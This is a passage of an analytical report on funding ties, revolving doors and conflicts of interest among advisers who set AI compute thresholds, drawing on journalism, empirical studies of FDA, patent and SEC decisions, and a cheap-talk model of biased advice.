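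| Epoch AI | Public estimates of models' training compute | $68 million over three years, agreed in 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Technical safety research and a governance team | $28.7 million over three years, agreed in 2025 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Research on compute governance | $11.5 million over two years, agreed in 2025 |

RAND's total adds up five gifts and assumes that no two reports describe the same one.

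A grant's share of the recipient's budget matters more than its size. CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy in its early years, so losing the funder's favour could have closed it. RAND takes in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mostly from the US government, and would have survived. But Open Philanthropy let RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend its gifts, which ties them to one person more closely than an ordinary research contract would.

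Epoch AI may be the recipient of safety philanthropy that matters most for thresholds, although it doesn't lobby for one. Outsiders often rely on its estimates to tell which models exceed 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Readers can check its methods, which limits how far a donor's preferences could distort the estimates. The larger risk is that nobody else funds competing estimates.

Coefficient Giving also approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. Counts of officials who leave for AI companies don't include moves like this one. An official who hopes for a large grant may have as much reason to please a foundation as one who hopes for a job at an AI company has to please the company.

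### Horizon's fellows in Washington

The Horizon Institute trains specialists in AI and biosecurity and places them in government and think tanks. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy effectively created it in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. By October 2023, the three senators leading on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

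Fortune (2023) exaggerated when it described the funder as "covertly wielding influence", because Horizon listed its fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy announced its grant. But a lobbyist or voter dealing with a senator's office would have had to look this up, which is why David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

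The money has also become harder to trace. Grantable lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, so Good Ventures gave about two-fifths of the total. Two grants in 2024, totaling $10.9 million, came through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which manage giving accounts for donors. The filings name the manager but not the donor. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the organization now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but he did not answer when Politico asked what share of its income still came from Open Philanthropy.

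Zwetsloot said that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The funder also said that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. Even without a screen, people who worry about catastrophe are probably more likely to apply for such a post.

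The fellows' work varied a good deal. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked largely on the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. The fellowships are good evidence of access, as are the figures on company lobbyists, but nobody has identified a threshold that a Horizon fellow wrote or changed.

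### RAND and the 10^26 reporting line

RAND was much more closely connected to a threshold, the 10^26 reporting line in section 4 of President Biden's October 2023 executive order. The same section set a line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data.

In a letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the order days before Biden signed it (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Politico had reported that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on section 4, but a RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also noted that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had made to a Senate subcommittee that September.

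The evidence that RAND helped with the drafting is stronger than any published evidence that a company influenced a compute threshold. By Cruz's count, RAND received $16 million from Open Philanthropy that same year for work on the risks of advanced AI. But the most important question here is who chose the 10^26 threshold. Cruz did not claim that RAND did, and nobody has published a draft that shows who did.

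The 10^26 threshold is also a strange choice for a captured adviser. No publicly known model had passed it when Biden signed the order, and campaigners have asked for 10^25 or 10^24. The order also required only reports, although in April 2023 Alstott had sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the internet. RAND told Politico that he did so because the proposal was not final, and that no funder could influence RAND's findings.

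If donors were steering the order through RAND, they got much less than RAND's scientist was asking for. A critic could answer that a threshold above every existing model is the easiest to get accepted, and that it would have covered more developers every year. This is plausible, but a similar case could be made for almost any threshold, so it doesn't help distinguish capture from ordinary persuasion. Evidence that RAND softened or hardened its advice after a grant would be more useful. Alstott and Matheny had worked together in the Biden White House before the 2023 grants, so the donors could have funded them for views they already held.

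In December 2023, leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent agency of what is now CAISI, with a different concern. NIST planned to fund outside research on AI safety without an open competition, and press reports had linked the plan to RAND. They also complained that findings in the field were often self-referential and had not been improved by criticism from other experts. These complaints don't depend on proving a donor's motives, and NIST could address them by advertising awards and sending the results to reviewers outside the funded network.

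### Why a grant escapes ethics law

Most ethics law would not have applied to any of this. A think tank that lives on grants earns nothing when a threshold is lowered, so section 208 does not cover its staff. Its donor has no model that could make the donor a party to a decision. The EU's form for panel members, however, includes a question about support from non-profits.

The closest American law, section 209 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to accept a salary, or an addition to her salary, from anyone but the government for her official work. The payer also commits a crime. The penalties are the same as under section 208.

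If a foundation paid a compute specialist $50,000 a year on top of her federal salary to help CAISI keep her, she and the foundation would both violate section 209. But the foundation could lawfully give the same $50,000 to a university for its research on AI policy. The university could then lend her to CAISI under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which allows an institution to keep paying the staff it lends. The foundation could also pay her directly if she advised as a special government employee, because section 209 exempts people with that status. Section 209 does not apply to Congress, where fellows are subject to each chamber's own rules.

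One loan shows why it matters who finally pays an adviser's salary. Matheny, who had founded CSET, joined the White House in 2021 and used the Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from the same centre. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, according to documents obtained by the Washington Examiner. The public therefore bore the cost, and Buchanan's tie to the funder was that he came from a centre that depended on its grants and might return there. He told the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

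Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, proposed a simpler rule for Congress, telling Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. The rule is clear, but it would bar nearly every Horizon AI fellow from working on AI, effectively ending the fellowship. It would also send some offices back to company lobbyists for technical help. Publishing each fellow's funders and assignments would be far less disruptive and would address the complaint about secrecy.

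### How many Scientific Panel members have such ties

At least six of the 60 members of the EU's Scientific Panel have a non-university employer that has received a grant from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. They are Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

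The first two have the best-documented ties. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) received $5.2 million in late 2022, according to Politico, and FAR.AI's 2025 grant is in the table above. The other four are included because their employers received earlier grants, so a rule covering only current funding might exclude some of them. When CAIS (2026) announced Mazeika's appointment, it wrote that the panel's mandate "sits squarely within" its aim of turning safety research into governance. That aim gives CAIS a stake in what its researcher advises, though no money depends on the advice.

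A wider rule would include any non-profit that relies on donors worried about catastrophic AI risk. It would add at least Hjalmar Wijk and Michael Chen of METR, which tests frontier models, and bring the total to eight, or 13% of the panel.

Neither rule counts a university as a funded employer, because a grant to one department is weak evidence about a researcher in another. Counting universities would add members such as the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The University of Cambridge lists him and two other current members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence as panellists. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems also announced three panellists. Some of these academics may hold project grants from the same funder, which their declarations would show, so the counts of six and eight are both minimums.

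Eight members can't send the Commission a formal alert on their own, because that takes a majority of the panel. They could have more influence on a narrow technical question. If only ten members knew how to count training compute and four of them worked for funded organisations, those four would be 40% of the people doing the work.

The count also can't measure outlook. Ó hÉigeartaigh has spent much of his career studying catastrophic risk, but neither rule includes him. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked the Commission to require broad consultation before the panel issues such alerts. A group that expected to control the panel would have little reason to ask, although consultation would also give the institute another chance to be heard.

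### The donors' ties to Anthropic

A threshold does not affect a charity's revenue, but some of the people behind Open Philanthropy have had a good deal at stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz took part in the company's first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. In October 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive.

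RAND was part of the same network. Matheny had just joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust when, in the month that Biden signed the executive order, the funder gave $10.5 million for him to spend as he chose. Muehlhauser was on the board that Matheny's trust helped to elect, and Matheny's staff had been helping with the order, which would apply to Anthropic. RAND said it had reviewed the trusteeship for conflicts and called Matheny "financially disinterested". That may be correct about money, but few conflict-of-interest officers would have been comfortable with the arrangement.

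Most of these people later reduced their ties to Anthropic. Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to Anthropic, so Cruz's description of him as a trustee nine months later was out of date. Muehlhauser left the board in 2024. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner.

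The transfer means that Moskovitz cannot profit personally, and he had already pledged in 2023 to spend any returns on philanthropy. But the charity still has a financial interest in Anthropic, because it will have more to give away if the company does well. Selling the stake and investing the money elsewhere would remove that interest.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. He has disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, and that she has pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge is not legally binding. If he had been a federal adviser, section 208 would have treated her shares as his own. Coefficient Giving has a conflict-of-interest policy for its staff, and acknowledges in the public summary that many of them have close personal ties to the communities it funds (Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*). The policy governs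 who decides on grants, so it doesn't help a government decide which of the funder's grantees to listen to.

These ties may grow. Anthropic's founders have committed to donate 80% of their founding stock, now worth billions of dollars, and Coefficient Giving says it is preparing for a possible wave of new donors. If much of the new money comes from Anthropic's founders and staff, money made at one laboratory will help pay the people who test that laboratory and advise governments on its duties. It would then be hard to keep treating industry money and safety money as separate.

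### David Sacks's charge and Anthropic's answer

Mint reported in September 2025 that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, saw Anthropic as part of a network of "AI doomers" and was suspicious of its links to what he considered an anti-Trump bureaucracy funded by Open Philanthropy. In May he had called the network's members "committed leftists" and "Trump haters". Open Philanthropy replied that it was nonpartisan and funded a wide range of projects.

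Sacks made the charge of capture in October 2025, in reply to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fears of advanced AI. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a rush of state laws that was damaging start-ups.

Dario Amodei answered a week later in a public statement. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, exempts companies with revenues below $500 million from its heavier duties. He also said that Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard.

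There is some evidence that Anthropic believes its own warnings, contrary to what the accusation of fear-mongering implies. According to Mint, Amodei held back an early version of the company's chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 because he feared starting a dangerous race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT first. Anthropic gave up an early lead when there was no frontier AI law to exploit. But sincere people can still push for rules that suit them, and showing capture depends more on the rules' effects than on the company's motives.

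Both men are partly right about the effects. SB 53's heavier duties do not apply to a start-up with revenues of $20 million, however much compute it uses, but they would apply to a challenger that had just passed both the revenue and compute thresholds. If complying costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of $500 million in revenue but 0.05% of $10 billion. Anthropic published a safety framework before the law required one, so its extra cost was probably small. An established company has a reason to like a rule that burdens a growing rival more, even if the rule is a good one.

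The claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for the state laws is much weaker. Many of those laws deal with deepfakes or require disclosure that a chatbot is not a person, and states could have passed them without Anthropic's influence. Sacks also had his own interests. Some officials privately questioned whether the Gulf chip deals he helped arrange could benefit companies in his portfolio, although an official close to him said his ethics waivers showed no conflict.

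Politico's 2023 reporting also undermines the idea of one coordinated campaign. People in the Open Philanthropy network, including Matheny, recommended licensing for advanced AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported it, but Clark opposed it in a tweet because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic declined to comment on the record about its policy goals, so he may have been giving only his own view. Even so, a co-founder of the company with the closest ties to the donors publicly rejected a policy their grantees were promoting. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources and so help small ones. Venkatasubramanian thought instead that limits on who could work on risky AI would favour today's leaders. He is more likely to be right about licences, which a newcomer must get before starting, than about a reporting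 duty that begins at 10^26 FLOP.

### Lobbying budgets and the critics' own funders

Defenders of the donors often reply that industry spends far more on influence, which is true of lobbying. Meta alone reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2024, while Anthropic reported less than $1 million. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the technology industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying the EU. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in early 2026.

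Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 is larger than any of these sums, but most of it pays for technical research, not lobbying. A fairer comparison would be a laboratory's research spending, which is larger still. Comparing the donors' money with lobbying budgets can also understate their influence. A threshold adviser rarely takes a lobbyist's word for how to count training compute, but she may well rely on a think tank report or an Epoch AI estimate. On a subject that few people understand, $10 million spent on experts could have more effect than the same sum spent on meetings with politicians.

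The critics also have funders. The Omidyar Network, set up by eBay's founder, supports groups that worry more about market power and present harms than about human extinction. Critics who want lighter rules can get money from wealthy technology investors. Venkatasubramanian compared Open Philanthropy's methods with those of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who had also paid to place technology experts around Washington.

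A rule aimed only at safety philanthropy would exempt all these funders, and whoever wrote it would be taking a side in the dispute over thresholds. A rule asking every adviser to name any funder that provided more than, say, a fifth of her employer's budget would treat all funders the same. It would have revealed CSET's dependence on Open Philanthropy at once, but probably not RAND's.

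## Whether financial and career ties change expert advice

Both claims of capture assume that a job, a shareholding or a grant changes what an adviser recommends. No published study appears to have tested this for threshold advisers. The closest AI research records ties but doesn't measure their effect. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the 17 authors of a 2024 article, which called for more evidence before strict AI regulation, had undisclosed affiliations with for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research. This is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it can't show that the five thought differently from the other 12, because all 17 signed the same text. Tran and colleagues compared comments from businesses, universities and other groups, but didn't compare individuals with and without ties.

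Researchers cannot easily test whether ties change advice on AI thresholds, because governments set very few thresholds, many people influence each one, and nobody can say afterwards what the correct figure was. A good test needs hundreds of similar decisions, each made by a named person whose interests are known. Such records exist for grant reviewers, drug advisers, patent examiners and enforcement lawyers.

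### Reviewers judging work close to their own

The US National Institutes of Health asks scientists to judge grant applications in their own fields. A reviewer who knows an area well can tell good projects from bad ones, but may also favour the area for its own sake. Either expertise or favouritism could explain a high score, so Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, estimated the two effects separately. She found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

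The benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, so choosing impartial reviewers instead might reduce the quality of the research that the NIH funds. "Weakly" suggests a narrow margin, so slightly more bias or slightly less expertise might have reversed the result.

Li studied intellectual closeness rather than money, so her results apply best to an academic who has built a career on compute thresholds, or to an engineer used to a former laboratory's way of counting. They are little help in judging an adviser with $3 million of shares, because owning shares does not give anyone expertise in measuring models.

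Bias can also do harm that doesn't show up when individual decisions are compared. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li told Love that a researcher who expects reviewers to be biased against her field may put less effort into her research and applications. In the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, she adds that students outside a "clubby" field might never enter it. Similarly, experts who think compute is the wrong measure might stop applying to panels full of people who have spent years refining it.

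### Votes on drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts, who report their financial interests, to vote on questions about new drugs. These committees are probably the closest parallel to a technical panel on AI. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

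Members whose only financial tie was to the drug's sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the sponsor as members with no ties. Odds are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote. For members who served on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high as for members with no ties. If 60% of members with no ties voted yes, these ratios would correspond to yes votes from about 69% of the first group and 88% of the second.

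FDA advisory committee members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from untied members (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48). The data are consistent with either no effect or a modest one. According to a press release about *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014), members who had received honoraria from both sides were less likely than untied members to support the sponsor.

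One explanation is that an expert who works for several rivals has no single company to please. Another is that companies compete to hire the most respected experts, who were less biased to begin with. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out that sponsors choose advisers who already like their drugs.

The finding about multiple ties applies to some AI questions better than others. A consultant to laboratories A, B and C may well be fair about whether A's newest model crosses a threshold, because a ruling against A could please B and C. But if the question is whether to raise the threshold, and all three want it raised, each of her ties gives her a reason to favor raising it. Each vote Pham-Kanter studied concerned one sponsor's drug, where competitors' interests are more likely to differ.

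Two earlier studies, including one that the FDA commissioned, found no statistically significant link between members' ties and their votes. Pham-Kanter, who had much more data, thought those studies had too little to detect some relationships. Four months after her paper, *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reported new research suggesting that members' conflicts had little practical effect on the outcome of votes. Ties could influence members' votes and still have little effect on outcomes. The median share of members with a conflict was about 13%, or one or two people on a committee of 12, and a small shift in their votes would change only a close result.

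A review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), found mixed evidence of a link between financial conflicts and members' votes. The link was much stronger for testimony from members of the public who spoke at the meetings. A quarter of these speakers disclosed financial conflicts, and their odds of giving favourable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times those of other speakers. Much of this difference may be due to selection, since companies have good reason to help their supporters attend. The nearest equivalents to these speakers in AI are representative members and people who answer public consultations.

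### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The best evidence that hopes of a job affect decisions comes from the US patent office. Its examiners often leave after a few years for higher-paying law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

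Patent examiners granted applications from firms that later hired them at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher than applications from other firms, a relative difference of 12.6% to 17.6%. The patents they granted to those firms were also weaker. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, and the examiners had made applicants narrow their claims less than usual.

An examiner might simply see better applications from some firms and then want to work there. Several features of the study make this unlikely to explain the whole result:

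- Within each technical unit, the office allocates applications almost at random, so examiners can't easily pick the strong ones.
- Examiners who later left were also lenient towards firms in the same postal district as their future employer, which they might have expected to apply to. They granted these firms 6.2% to 11% more patents.
- The leniency averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak ones.
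- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were likelier to look for work. Those who stayed at the office did not.

Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that this can happen without a corrupt bargain. An examiner may avoid annoying people she is about to ask for a job, and American rules on seeking employment apply only once she has contacted one of them.

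An official deciding whether a particular model exceeds a threshold is in a similar position to a patent examiner. She may judge a company that could hire her, largely on her own, with few colleagues who have time to check her decision. The gap between her pay and what industry offers is probably wider than at the patent office, where an examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 and a newly qualified patent attorney up to $160,000. Setting a general threshold is much less similar, because many people take part in that decision and it affects several possible employers at once.

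In the same data, patents granted by examiners who later left received about 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. The examiners who left may have been better overall, except when a future employer was involved. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to infer much from the difference, but they warn that restricting later jobs could reduce examiners' effort as well as deter recruits.

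### Lawyers who became tougher before leaving

At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, the evidence mostly points the other way. A lawyer there who later wants to defend companies against the SEC could go easy on them to win their favour, or prosecute aggressively to prove her skill, since defence firms pay for people who know how to build a strong case.

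*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tested which motive dominated by tracing the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

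SEC lawyers who later joined firms specialising in SEC defence had obtained tougher outcomes while in government. Damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings 6.8% more likely and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely for lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation than for those who joined one at the median. The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, associates some signs of favouritism with lawyers based in Washington and with defence firms that employed many former SEC staff. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither systematically tougher nor softer than their colleagues. There is little other evidence about people arriving from industry, although law firms are not themselves the companies that the SEC regulates.

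A law firm gains business when companies fear the SEC, so it can value a prosecutor who was tough on another firm's client. An AI laboratory that hires a strict evaluator, by contrast, might be hiring the person who delayed its own product. It might still want her skill, as a bank wants a good auditor, but she can't count on that while she is deciding its case.

The study also covers only cases that the SEC chose to bring. An official who wanted to please a future employer could have dropped the case against it, and the SEC doesn't publish data on people it investigated but never charged. The researchers say they can't tell how the revolving door affects rule-making, which is the work a threshold adviser does. *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"* (Hayes, 2015) examines how the researchers measured lawyers' career incentives and the strength of the SEC's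 oversight.

The patent and SEC results are compatible, because an official can work harder in general and still favour one likely employer. Credit-rating analysts seem to have done both. Tabakovic and Wollmann review two studies of these analysts, who gave higher ratings to companies they later joined, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. In one of the studies, the analysts were also more accurate overall. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier work on bank examiners tended not to find capture. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on departures from the SEC inconclusive, while CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the effects differ by agency. Nobody has studied these effects at an agency that tests AI models.

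### Grants from foundations

There seems to be no comparable study of whether grants from advocacy groups or charitable foundations change expert advice. Research on conflicts of interest has concentrated on companies, perhaps because their financial stake is easy to identify. Even *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026), which covers advocacy groups, is about groups that take drug companies' money. It measures how common ties to these groups are among FDA committee representatives, not how the representatives vote.

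A lack of evidence doesn't show that foundation money is harmless. A researcher at an institute with one dominant donor is more like a drug adviser with one sponsor than one with several, which gives some reason to worry about dependence on a single funder. But donors often choose people who already agree with them, so a study would have to follow the same experts before and after a grant to separate the grant's influence from the donor's selection.

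### When disclosure makes advice worse

Most conflict rules rely on disclosure, which assumes that people who know about an adviser's interest will discount the advice by roughly the right amount. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. According to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, 146 students took part, and the six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06. Some students estimated the value of each jar and earned more for accurate guesses. Others advised them, and some of these advisers earned more when the estimates were high.

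Students who learned of an adviser's bias did not discount the advice as much as they should have, and advisers exaggerated more when the experimenters disclosed the bias. The advisers felt that the warning morally licensed them to mislead, and they had a strategic reason to exaggerate further if they expected students to discount their advice. Students who received the warning could therefore end up worse off than those who did not.

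Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) followed up with *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, which examined both motives. In a later experiment described by Carnegie Mellon University, 97 pairs of advisers and advisees estimated the number of filled dots on a grid, and disclosure again led conflicted advisers to give higher figures. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy tested a setting closer to a market, where advisers had a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

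Some laboratory experiments find that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that many of these results don't apply to real life, because the experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. The paper is about medicine, where bias is seldom so obvious. The same is true in AI policy, since an adviser who owns shares in an AI lab may sincerely believe that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too low.

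The coin experiments also have limits, because the students were strangers to each other, had little at stake and had no colleagues who could contradict them. Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* reports that the researchers themselves were cautious about generalising. Scientific Panel members give advice under their own names to officials who hear many other experts, which should discourage open exaggeration.

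Readers still don't know how much to discount an expert's advice. A published declaration may show that a member holds more than EUR 10,000 of shares in a laboratory, but not whether her preferred threshold is too high by 5% or by a factor of five. Moore suggested that people should try harder to remove conflicts rather than only disclose them. Disclosure can help remove them, because someone who must publish a shareholding may sell it first. The Carnegie Mellon researchers point out that this benefit doesn't depend on the audience using the information.

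### A model of biased advice

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah accept in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure would probably work if everyone were fully rational. But in the standard economic model of that case, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, a known bias still keeps an adviser from conveying much of the information they could give.

Suppose the right threshold is somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, 0 means 10^25, 0.5 means 10^26 and 1 means 10^27, and every value is equally likely to be right. Only the adviser knows the right number. The government wants to choose that number, but she wants one 0.1 higher, which means a threshold about 1.6 times the right one. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen number and the one it wants. The government knows her bias but can't check what she says, and it can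 choose any threshold after hearing her.

An expert who wants the government to use a figure 0.1 higher than her real estimate can't credibly give an exact figure. If the government believed her, she would add 0.1. If it subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, she would add 0.2, and so on. She can credibly give only a vague answer, such as "low" or "high".

Let *c* be the point where she switches from "low" to "high". When she says "low", the government knows only that the truth is between 0 and *c*, so its best choice is the midpoint, *c*/2. When she says "high", it chooses (1 + *c*)/2. For her to switch at *c*, she must be indifferent there, so her preferred number, *c* + 0.1, must lie exactly halfway between the government's two choices:

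*c* + 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = 0.25 + *c*/2

This gives *c* = 0.3, or about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If she says "low", the government sets the threshold at 0.15, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If she says "high", it sets the threshold at 0.65, or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Three credible answers are impossible. By the same reasoning about indifference, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Even if the lowest range had almost no width, the other two would need widths of at least 0.4 and 0.8, which together exceed the whole scale.

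An expert with bias *b* switches from answering "low" to answering "high" at 0.5 − 2*b*. At *b* = 0.25, which means she wants a threshold about 3.2 times too high, that point reaches 0, so she answers "high" whatever she knows and the government learns nothing from her answer.

The table gives the most informative result possible for each bias. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance from the right threshold, expressed as a multiple.

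| Bias | Threshold the adviser wants, compared with the right one | Different credible answers | Typical error in the government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The same | Any figure | None |
| 0.05 | 1.3 times as high | 3 | Factor of 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 times as high | 2 | Factor of 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times as high | 2 | Factor of 3.1 |
| 0.25 or more | At least 3.2 times as high | 1, which conveys nothing | Factor of 3.8 |

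A financial stake can also hurt the adviser herself. If the right threshold is 10^26 and her shares lead her to prefer 1.6 × 10^26, the government can't trust an exact figure from her. She has to say "high", and the government sets 2 × 10^26, which is above even the threshold she wants. She would do better if she could sell her shares and then give the exact figure.

In the model, full disclosure stops the government from being misled on average but makes the advice less precise. If the adviser hid a bias of 0.1 and the government took her at her word, the threshold would usually be 1.6 times too high, a smaller error than the factor of 2.2 after disclosure. This doesn't justify secrecy, because a government that doesn't know about a bias doesn't know its size either. With a hidden bias of 0.5, the typical error would be a factor of about 6.5, much worse than if the government ignored the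 adviser.

The case for excluding her depends on who would replace her. An adviser without ties who knows less than she does would be more useful if their honest estimates were typically wrong by less than a factor of 2.2, but less useful if they were typically wrong by a factor of three. The reviewers Li studied faced the same trade-off, and the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

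### Adding a second expert

In 2001, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended the model to a government that consults two experts in turn. Both know the right answer, and the second hears what the first says.

If two experts are biased in the same direction, the government gains nothing by hearing both. Suppose two advisers from laboratories want thresholds that are too high by 0.05 and 0.1. The government does as well by consulting only the less biased one, because neither has a reason to expose a figure that is slightly too high. Hearing the second adviser can make the advice seem better supported without adding any information.

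If two experts are biased in opposite directions, the government always gains by hearing both. A campaigner who wants a lower threshold has a reason to challenge a laboratory adviser who overstates the figure. One round of advice and challenge can't reveal the right number exactly, because the campaigner would also challenge some honest figures. Krishna and Morgan show that the government may learn the exact number if the first adviser can then answer the challenge.

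This result depends heavily on both experts being fully informed. The campaigner can expose an exaggeration only because she also knows the true figure. In practice, the laboratory has training records she has never seen, so she may suspect that its figure is wrong but be unable to say by how much. Unless both experts can see the same records, putting opponents on the same panel produces more disagreement but not necessarily more information.

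### How real panels differ from the model

No real adviser knows the right threshold, and different advisers know different things, such as how one laboratory counts reinforcement learning or how well a test predicts danger. So it may still be worth consulting two advisers with the same bias, contrary to Krishna and Morgan's result, if one worked on training and the other on cyber attacks.

The government doesn't know how large an expert's bias is, and may even mistake its direction. For example, a shareholder in the largest laboratory might gain from a lower threshold and recommend one that is too low. If the government assumed she favored a higher threshold and adjusted her advice downwards, it would make the error worse.

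Officials can check some of what advisers say, although in the model they cannot. When a laboratory engineer says that a training run took 8 × 10^25 FLOP, an official with access to the logs can test the claim. If lying is risky, a biased adviser has to rely on leaving things out, and an official who knows that a record exists can draw conclusions from a refusal to produce it. The model fits better for judgements about how dangerous an AI system is at a given level of compute, because these are much harder to check.

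The model's adviser also cares only about the outcome. Real experts value their reputations, advise more than once and write joint opinions with colleagues who may object to a bad argument. Most would presumably be uncomfortable lying outright for a small gain.

The model also treats every difference between what the adviser and the government want as bias, whatever its cause. An adviser who wants a lower threshold because she cares more than ministers do about a small risk of catastrophe affects the result in the same way as one who owns shares in a testing company. Selling shares would remove only the bias that comes from owning them.

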